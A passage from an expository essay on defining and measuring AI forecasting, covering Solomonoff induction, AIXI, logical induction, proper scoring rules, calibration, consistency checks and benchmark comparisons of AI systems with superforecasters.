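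The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, aimed at Carnap's logic. Sterkenburg presents it as a conflict between two reasonable requirements for a universal method: it should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method can meet both, so no computer can satisfy the absolute definition if it is read literally.

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can generate must itself be roughly *n* bits long. Predictors only slightly longer than that exist, so a longer predictor can fail only on more complicated sequences. Legg also describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose first *n* bits, for large enough *n*, take fewer than 2^*n* computing steps to produce. That covers practically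 anything a real computer could print. But the predictor would take impractically long to run, so for most ordinary events the obstacle is computing time, not the diagonal argument.

Legg also shows that, above some level of complexity, no proof can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. He puts this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and axioms. Builders of very general predictors would therefore have to rely on experiment.

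### A predictor inside the world it predicts

A person who sees a predictor's forecasts can produce a sequence of events that defeats it. Suppose a system announces each morning how likely Anna is to take the bus, and Anna walks whenever the figure is 50% or more and rides whenever it is less. Any number the system announces will be on the wrong side of 50%. More computing power wouldn't help, because the announcement itself changes what Anna does. Keeping the forecast secret removes the problem, unless Anna can run the same program herself.

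Solomonoff's guarantee also doesn't apply to a world that contains his predictor. It covers worlds that a program could generate, and no program can generate the predictor's forecasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about AIXI, an ideal agent built on Solomonoff's method. If AIXI meets another agent that also runs AIXI, none of its hypotheses is the true description of its surroundings. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to define such failures precisely and prove that they occur. A real machine could belong to a computable world, but then the diagonal argument applies to it.

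### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. In the example with 010101, someone could design a reference machine on which "alternate six times, then print 1s" is a built-in 2-bit command. If the alternating program still takes 10 bits, the probability that the next bit is 0 falls from 97% to 0.4%.

The choice of machine matters little in the long run. A translator program lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the translator's length. With a 5,000-bit translator, the limit on the total squared error rises by at most 1,733, however long the sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of machine.

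For short sequences, the predictions can depend entirely on the choice of reference machine. Sterkenburg points out that two machines' probabilities for the same sequence can differ by any ratio. So even with unlimited computing, Solomonoff's method wouldn't determine the probabilities for the first election under a new constitution. It leaves the choice of machine open, as Carnap's logic does the choice of *λ*. The convergence theorem holds for all reference machines, so it gives no reason to prefer one, though some do seem more natural than others.

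### No free lunch

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that a general-purpose predictor is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that, under these theorems, no algorithm does better than any other on average if the average gives equal weight to every possible problem of a certain type.

If all eight sequences of three bits are equally likely, earlier bits carry no information about later ones, and every predictor is right half the time on average. After 00, for example, the third bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, because 000 and 001 are equally likely. The same holds after 01, 10 and 11.

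This shows that data alone are never enough. A predictor has to treat some sequences as more likely than others before it sees any data, and it will fail if the world doesn't match those assumptions. But the result doesn't show that general prediction is hopeless in a world with patterns, because it gives every sequence equal weight. That is a strange assumption, since nearly all long sequences are noise. Fewer than one in 500 can be compressed by even 10 bits, so an average over all of them mostly measures how well a predictor does on sequences with nothing to predict.

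*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that the no-free-lunch theorem no longer holds if simpler problems get more weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks suit it well. Sterkenburg is less convinced by such appeals to simplicity, because every computable method still has biases that suit some situations and not others, and the useful work is finding out which. These views are compatible. The no-free-lunch theorems don't refute the comparative definition, since human experts live in the same structured world and need helpful biases just as much.

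### What AIXI adds to prediction

Legg and Hutter turned Solomonoff's idea into a measure of intelligence for agents that act. An agent *π* and an environment *μ* take turns: the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is agent *π*'s expected total reward in environment *μ*, and 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. A chess computer such as Deep Blue scores very low because it gets a lot of reward in one environment and little elsewhere.

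AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It weights all environments as Solomonoff's method does, predicts the outcome of each course of action in each one, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI's score includes goals and planning as well as prediction, as Legg and Hutter's playground example shows. In the first round, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a reward of 1/32, or climb for no reward and then slide down in the next round for a reward of 1/4. Two agents may both predict these outcomes correctly, but one that maximizes only the next reward will rest forever and score lower than one that plans two steps ahead. The absolute and comparative definitions don't distinguish between these agents.

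A bad choice of machine does far more harm to AIXI than to a predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that it can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Suppose the shortest programs describe worlds in which leaving a certain routine ends all future reward. AIXI will then stick to the routine and never find out that leaving is harmless. A predictor can't get trapped like this, because it sees the next bit whatever it forecasts. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective", since it depends on the machine.

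Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AIXI perhaps the only mathematical account of AGI with a formal proof. The proof shows that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment and match it in all the others. But Leike and Hutter prove that every possible way of behaving has this property within the class of computable environments, so the property doesn't indicate intelligence. Bennett proposes replacing AIXI with a computable agent that picks the least restrictive rules that fit its examples. The optimality proof for that agent assumes that all tasks expressible in a fixed, finite vocabulary are equally likely. This avoids AIXI's uncomputability, but someone still has to choose the vocabulary.

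### Logical induction

Solomonoff's method assumes unlimited computing power, so it can't represent a person's uncertainty about a distant digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory can't either, because it requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2.

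*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this demand with one a computer can meet. The reasoner sets daily prices in an imagined market for mathematical statements, while a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The traders are programs that run in reasonable (polynomial) time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

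Suppose the reasoner always charged 5 cents for a share that pays $1 if the *n*th digit of pi is a 7. If about one in ten of these shares paid out, a simple trader that kept buying them as *n* grows would gain 5 cents per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, provided that no fast method can predict the digits.

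Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader with a small share for each. Every day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the rules make traders adjust their orders gradually as prices change. No single trader can make unlimited profits, because then the combined trader would too, and the prices prevent that.

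The diagonal argument still applies to this algorithm, so it can't be right about every statement. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and worth $1. Otherwise it is false and worth nothing. A logical inductor's prices for such statements settle very close to 50 cents. They are wrong by about half a dollar every day, but an efficient trader can't profit from this, because the price is too close to 50 cents for the trader to tell which way to bet.

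A machine could in principle meet a definition of AGI built on this idea, but only in the very long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and doesn't choose what to think about. They also prove that no computable rule can determine how long the price of a provable statement will take to get close to $1. They do show that good reasoning with limited computing power can have an exact definition that some machine satisfies.

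### Can an uncomputable ideal define anything?

Critics of AIXI as a definition of intelligence object that a definition nobody can use to build an intelligent agent isn't a definition. They also doubt that the universe holds enough resources for a useful approximation. Defenders reply that AIXI can be formalised even though it can't be built, and that real agents are intelligent to the degree that they approximate it. They compare this to engineers working with integrals they can't compute exactly, and to a cook pouring about half a cup of water when a recipe specifies the number of molecules.

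The critics ask too much of a definition. Once mathematicians have fixed a reference machine, they can state exactly what Solomonoff's predictor is and prove results about it, such as the limit of 347, without anyone having to build it.

But the comparison with the cook fails, because a cook can measure the water in the cup. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's probabilities, so in general nobody can check how far a forecast is from them. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable predictor, someone could choose a reference machine and a limit on computing time that would make it count as an approximation. The claim that every intelligent agent approximates AIXI therefore rules nothing out unless its defender first picks a reference machine and justifies the choice.

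Even with the machine fixed, a close approximation to the ideal may predict far worse than the ideal in rare environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total log penalty is, on average, only slightly higher than the ideal's. If the difference is 0.001 bits, the predictor's extra squared error, averaged over environments by their weights, is less than 0.0007. In a single rare environment, though, the extra error can be of the order of 0.001 × 2^*K*, and Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments reach this order. For *K* = 30, it is about a million. A rare environment contributes almost nothing to the average, so training hardly penalises very bad forecasts there. Li and Teng suggest this helps explain why language models can do well on broad benchmarks and badly on unusual tasks, and they recommend giving important but rare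 kinds of task a larger share of the training data.

This is a problem for the absolute definition, which covers every event, however rare. The ideal predictor is still useful for working out what perfect prediction would involve, but no machine could pass a test that required matching it. The comparative definition avoids this problem because evaluators can judge forecasts by what happened instead of by their distance from an ideal.

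## How to measure who knows a distribution better

Nobody can look up the correct probabilities, so testing the comparative definition requires grading forecasts by what happens afterwards. Some ways of grading give forecasters a reason to state probabilities they don't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned meteorologists that forecasters may end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will get a good grade than to predict the weather.

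### Scores that reward honest forecasts

One simple method penalizes forecasters by the distance between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose you believe the chance of rain is 70%. If you report 70%, your penalty is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry, so your expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If you report 100%, your expected penalty is only 0.30, so the method rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in a closely related "linear score".

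Brier fixed this by squaring the distance. The Brier score of a forecast *s* is (1 − *s*)² if the event happens and *s*² if it doesn't, and evaluators average it over all questions. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he added the squared distance for rain to the squared distance for no rain. Some statisticians flip the sign so that higher scores are better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats lower scores as better.

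A scoring rule is proper if stating your real probability gives you the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives you a worse one. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes one line. If your probability is *p* and you state *s*, your expected score is

*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*² = *p* − 2*ps* + *s*² = (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

A forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*s* − *p*)² is zero only if *s* = *p*. By contrast, a rule that counts how often the outcome forecast as likelier happens is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

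The same formula also measures knowledge. If *p* is the correct probability given everything that either forecaster knows, then *p*(1 − *p*) is the loss that nobody with that evidence can avoid, and (*s* − *p*)² is the loss from being wrong. Two forecasters who answer the same question share the unavoidable loss, so it cancels when we subtract their scores. Over many questions, the difference between their average scores estimates the difference between their average squared errors, even though nobody knows *p* for any question.

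The other common choice is the logarithmic score, the −log₂ penalty from the proof of Solomonoff's bound. Its expected value also splits into an unavoidable part and a penalty for error, which here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*p* log₂(*p*/*s*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*))

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, an expert says 60% and an AI says 75%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Part due to error | Expected log score (bits) | Part due to error |
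|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 70% | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Expert: 60% | 0.2200 | 0.0100 | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| AI: 75% | 0.2125 | 0.0025 | 0.891 | 0.009 |

Evaluators can score forecasts of a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature with the continuous ranked probability score. They take the forecast probability that the temperature will stay below each possible threshold and add up the Brier scores over all thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery recommend this score partly because it gives credit for near misses. If the temperature turns out to be 15 degrees, a narrow forecast centred on 14 does better than an equally narrow one centred on 20.

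### When two fair scores disagree

The two scores give the same ranking for the AI and the expert above, but they don't always. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 20%. The first does better on the Brier score, with an error of 0.0081 against 0.0100. The second does much better on the log score, with an error of 0.05 bits against 0.21.

Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference between the Brier score and the log score in terms of decisions. People take a precaution when the probability of some harm is above a threshold, and their thresholds differ. A concert organiser might rent a tent at a 40% chance of rain, while a town below a dam might evacuate at a 1% chance that the dam fails. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who says 1% when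 the true probability is somewhat higher may be accurate enough for the organiser, but the same error may be dangerous for the town.

"Better than experts" is therefore incomplete without a scoring rule, and the choice of rule should depend on how people will use the forecasts. The absolute definition doesn't require this choice, because a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule.

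### How many questions a test needs

Luck can hide a real lead for a long time. Suppose the expert and the AI from the table forecast a series of independent events, each with a true chance of 70%, and the expert always answers 60% while the AI always answers 75%. When the event happens, the AI's score is better by 0.16 − 0.0625 = 0.0975. When it doesn't, the AI's score is worse by 0.5625 − 0.36 = 0.2025. The AI's average lead is 0.7 × 0.0975 − 0.3 × 0.2025 = 0.0075 per question. The standard deviation of the lead on a single question is about 0.137, or 18 times the average.

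After *n* questions, the average lead has a standard error of 0.137/√*n*. Researchers often ask for a lead of two standard errors before they rule out luck, and the expected lead reaches that size at

*n* = (2 × 0.137 / 0.0075)² ≈ 1,340

Even with 1,340 questions, the AI has only about an even chance of passing, because its observed lead will fall below the expected one by chance about half the time. It needs about 2,700 questions for an 80% chance of passing. After 100 questions, the expert would still be ahead about 29% of the time. Even a perfect forecaster who said 70% every time would need about 340 questions for the expected lead over this expert to reach two standard errors.

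These figures are for independent events. A thousand questions about stock prices in the same week may all depend on one interest rate decision, and then evaluators learn much less from them than from a thousand unrelated questions.

The figures also assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. If the AI and the expert faced separate sets of these events, each would need about 4,330 questions, because the effects of luck on their scores would no longer partly cancel out. Separate sets may also differ in difficulty, which would distort the comparison. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, always forecasting 2% scores about 0.02 without any skill, while a perfect forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) studies AI systems on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasts about real events, and attributes 62%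 of the variance in performance to question difficulty. Murphy therefore compares systems question by question, while ForecastBench adjusts its rankings for difficulty.

### Why calibration isn't enough

The three election observers showed that forecasters with different knowledge can all be calibrated. A proper score can tell them apart because it also rewards sharpness, which means giving probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster always says 30%. Another says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and each forecast matches how often it rains on those days. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better average Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.21.

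Sharpness helps only when knowledge supports it. A third forecaster who rounds the second one's figures to 100% and 0% is wrong on one day in ten and scores 0.10. This forecaster is overconfident, but still does much better than the calibrated one who always says 30%. A standard way of breaking down the Brier score explains why:

average score = unavoidable loss without any skill + cost of miscalibration − gain from telling days apart

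| Forecaster | Loss without skill | Cost of miscalibration | Gain from telling days apart | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The third forecaster's result is very different under the log score. A forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, and no later success can offset that penalty.

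Brier's data showed a similar mix of skill and overconfidence. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain became more common as the stated probability rose, but it fell only half the time when the forecaster had given it 80% or more. Brier concluded that forecasters like this should adjust their scale, and added that a good match between stated probabilities and frequencies doesn't by itself show that forecasts are useful.

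A stronger reason to distrust calibration tests is that a forecaster can do well on them even when every forecast is wrong. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated 10,000 forecasts by each of four imaginary forecasters. One knew the true distribution every time, and another knew only the long-run average. A third, the master forecaster, passed each task at random to one of three students. One student always aimed too high, another aimed too low, and the last gave too wide a range. All of the students' forecasts were wrong, but their errors offset each other so well that the master looked almost perfect on a standard calibration test, as did the other three forecasters.

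Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts and ranking forecasters with proper scores. Under the comparative definition, an AI may therefore know much less than the experts even if it is well calibrated, or more even if it is badly calibrated.

### Leading on average and leading in every field

A better average score doesn't show that a system leads in every field. Suppose an AI's Brier score is better than the experts' by 0.02 in weather and worse by 0.01 in medicine. If 80% of the questions are about weather and 20% are about medicine, the AI leads overall by 0.014. If those shares are reversed, it trails by 0.004.

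*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varies sharply with the subject and the wording of the question. An average can hide such differences, as Murphy's results show. He compared his system with a simple baseline that copied market prices where they existed and otherwise used past frequencies. On an index from 0 to 100, based on the Brier score, the system led by 3.4 points overall, which luck is unlikely to explain. But most of this lead came from questions about data series such as share prices, where the system led by 4.5 points. Its 2.3-point lead on questions from prediction markets could easily be luck, and the test had too few of these questions (200) to tell whether the lead was real.

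Proving a lead in every field takes far more evidence than proving one on average. Suppose an AI is better in all of 20 fields, by the same margin as in the example with 60% and 75%. With 2,700 questions per field, the AI has an 80% chance of passing in any one field, but only about a 1% chance of passing in all 20. For an 80% chance of passing in all 20, the test would need about 6,200 questions per field, or 124,000 in total. A system that met the comparative definition could therefore repeatedly fail a reasonable test of it. Evaluators could relax the test, for example by requiring only that the AI not clearly lose in any field, but then weak systems would be able to pass a small test.

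### Epistemic efficiency

Yudkowsky proposed a stricter standard in the Arbital page *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. A system is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if you could tell that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate.

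Yudkowsky compares this to the price of a heavily traded stock. The price may turn out badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably tell beforehand whether it is too high or too low. If a theory of the economy implies that a large company's shares will predictably rise by 10% next month, we conclude that the theory is wrong. We should be equally sceptical of people who think they can improve on an efficient system's estimates.

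If a system is efficient relative to you, then once you know its probability for an event, you should use that probability whatever else you know. If it gives rain a 60% chance, you should too. Someone with better satellite images might say 70%, but the system is still efficient relative to you if nothing you know gives you reason to go above 60%. The language models in Lee and colleagues' simulated cities fail this test, because anyone who knew that they overestimate rare events could improve their forecasts by lowering the probabilities of those events.

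A system is efficient relative to the experts if its forecast is always still the best probability after taking any expert's knowledge into account. Its expected score is then at least as good as theirs under any proper scoring rule, because an expert who gives a different probability cannot expect to score better. But a system can score better than the experts in every field without being efficient, since the experts may still know something that would improve its forecasts.

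A comment on the page argues that any superintelligence would be efficient. It would correct every bias it knew about, and it would predict its own remaining errors better than humans could, so humans couldn't predict an error that it had missed. The second step is weak because being better overall doesn't mean being better every time. A person with private information may foresee a mistake that a much more intelligent system has no way to notice. Another commenter doubts that the threshold matters much for safety, since systems that are smarter than people in some ways can already raise most of the same problems.

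### How a worse forecaster can improve a better one

Suppose an AI and a doctor both predict whether new drugs will succeed in trials. The AI has read the published results but doesn't know the doctor's impression from treating some of the patients. The doctor hasn't read the results. The results are either strong or weak, the doctor's impression is either good or bad, and all four combinations are equally common.

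| Published results | Doctor's impression | True chance of success | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Good | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | Bad | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| Weak | Good | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Weak | Bad | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated, but the AI is clearly the better forecaster, with an expected Brier score of 0.16 against the doctor's 0.24. Yet its forecast is always 10 points too low when the doctor has a good impression and 10 points too high when the impression is bad. Someone who corrected the AI's forecasts for this would score 0.15, so the AI isn't efficient relative to the doctor.

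This benefit appears only if people combine the forecasts in the right way. A simple average of the two would score 0.175, which is worse than the AI alone, because averaging pulls the AI's well-founded figures towards 50%.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) applies this idea to prediction markets. A model that copies the market price can get a good Brier score without adding any information. The researchers, who also develop forecasting systems, measured how much a forecast improves predictions that already use the price. The gain was about 0.001 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) for language models up to the GPT-5 generation, over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It was about 0.09 nats for superforecasters, people with a proven record of being among the most accurate forecasters. The human figure comes from a single round in 2024, so the size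 of the gap is uncertain.

Subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's score doesn't show who copied the market. If all the forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Vaticinus Research therefore suggests reporting accuracy and added information separately. The measure of added information is useful for comparing large groups but far too noisy to rank individual systems.

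### Rare events

A proper score works poorly for rare events because the outcomes that would reveal a mistake hardly ever happen. Suppose a type of industrial accident has a true chance of 0.1% per plant each year. One forecaster says 0.1% and another says 0.01%, which is ten times too low. If they forecast 1,000 plants for a year, there is a 37% chance that no accident happens, in which case the wrong forecaster gets the better score. The correct forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors only after roughly 20,000 forecasts with the Brier score, or about 11,000 with the log score.

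In a test that mixes common and rare events, understating a small risk barely changes the average Brier score. Understating the accident risk tenfold adds 0.0000008 to the expected score, while forecasting a 60% chance of rain instead of 70% adds 0.01, over 12,000 times as much. Under the log score, the penalty for the rain forecast is only about 15 times the penalty for the accident forecast. A developer who wants a good average Brier score therefore has almost no reason to get small risks right.

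Murphy's system raises any submitted probability below 2% to 2% and lowers any above 98% to 98%. This protects a forecaster from heavy penalties for overconfidence on ordinary questions, but it records a risk of 1 in 50,000 as 1 in 50.

Evaluators can pool many similar rare events, such as accidents at thousands of plants, or replay a simulated world many times, as Lee and colleagues did. Neither approach directly measures who better knows the probability of an event with few precedents, such as a nuclear war.

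### Distant events and consistency checks

A forecast about 2050 can't be scored until 2050, when the system that made it will probably be long out of use. Evaluators can still ask the system several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this approach for systems that may be more accurate than the people judging them. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

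Systems far above human level can fail such checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human, on positions where rotating or mirroring the board can't affect who should win. In one of the worst cases, the program's estimate of a player's winning chances changed by 69%. Large changes were very rare, but people could recognise them as errors without knowing the correct estimate.

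Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules of probability. One is that the chance of *A*, multiplied by the chance of *B* if *A* happens, must equal the chance of both. They measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, like the 20 cents that de Finetti's buyer was certain to lose. Their measure is stricter for small probabilities. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite miss 100% by 10 percentage points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the first pair gives a violation of about 0.010 and the second gives 0.057.

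They then compared violations with Brier scores on events that had already happened. For the rule about *A* and *B*, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. But for the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. They tested only a small group of models from 2024, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks.

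A larger and more recent study, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), found a closer link. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 related questions about the next day's share returns in each of 100 cases. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, 38.33% of a small rise and 81.67% of one or the other. At those prices, a trader could buy tickets paying $1 on each of the first two outcomes for 78.33 cents in total, sell a similar ticket on the third for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened.

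The models' rankings for consistency and accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in consistency, but only 32 in Brier score. Since consistency doesn't depend on outcomes, it isn't affected by the luck that slows down ordinary tests, and Andrews and Sarkar could also measure it for returns several years ahead.

The way evaluators ask questions greatly affects how consistent a model's answers are. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate conversation in most of their experiments. A note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" made the answers of the model they studied most closely much less consistent. When they put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues judged that most models already handle logically related markets reliably.

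Consistency is necessary for perfect prediction, because the correct probabilities on a given information base never contradict each other. A single clear violation shows, before any outcome is known, that a system doesn't meet the absolute definition. It also shows that the system isn't epistemically efficient relative to anyone who can spot the violation and bet against it. The system could still meet the comparative definition, because human experts are inconsistent too.

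Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every share will rise by 150% is consistent. Someone who always says 50% passes several of the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues but fails the one about *A* and *B*, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. Training for accuracy looks more promising, because *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier paper by Andrews, cites evidence that models trained on the actual outcomes of forecasts also become more consistent. If developers start training models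 to pass consistency checks, good results on those checks will be weaker evidence that the models are accurate on distant events.

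## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems and the best human forecasters performed so similarly that neither was clearly ahead in the two main public comparisons. These comparisons come closest to testing the comparative definition directly, although most of the humans in them are generalists rather than experts in one field.

The use of superforecasters as the human benchmark goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The economics writer Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how Tetlock gathered checkable predictions from political and economic experts and found that they did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group of skilled forecasters, the superforecasters. Matching them is therefore probably harder than matching the experts in politics and economics,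 but it may be easier in fields where specialists know things that a generalist can't look up.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the test has two kinds of yes/no question, dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and published data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from four forecasting platforms and ask, for example, whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. Each kind counts for half the overall score.

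The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while today's AI systems answer new ones, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Suppose forecasters of known ability average a Brier score of 0.16 on the old questions and 0.20 on the new ones. The new set then looks harder by 0.04, so a system that scores 0.14 on it gets an adjusted score of 0.10. The real adjustment is more elaborate, and the institute admits that it becomes less reliable over time.

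In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. The institute has since moved to an index that equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight 100. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a critique by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

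In July the institute announced that several systems had likely matched superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning before producing a final forecast. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

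The institute tested whether the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these rules out a real difference, but the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

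By the time of Harford's column in October, the superforecasters had scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored a little over 61, so only specialised systems had reached parity with the superforecasters.

AI also matched the benchmark sooner than most people expected, though it has not clearly beaten it. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Some respondents already doubted how much a win would mean. One, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark by chance. That objection is weaker now that several companies'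 systems have come close at once.

The obvious remedy is to ask superforecasters and AI systems the same new questions. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and according to Harford, it was gathering more human forecasts in October. Until those questions resolve, the claim of parity depends on the adjustment.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

In the FutureEval tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and a large field of AI bots answer the same questions in the same weeks, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered 173 bots on 297 questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these. The organisers picked a team of the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team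 through luck on the 99 questions.

Each side is then treated as a team, whose forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' probabilities. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability), using the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the bots give an event 70%, the professionals give it 75% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.75), or about −6.9. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.30/0.25), or about +18.2.

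| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The figures through spring come from Metaculus, and the summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much.

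Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means that equally skilled teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The approximate interval in the table is calculated from that p-value, and it is consistent with either the professionals or the bots being six points better. The improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck, but the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

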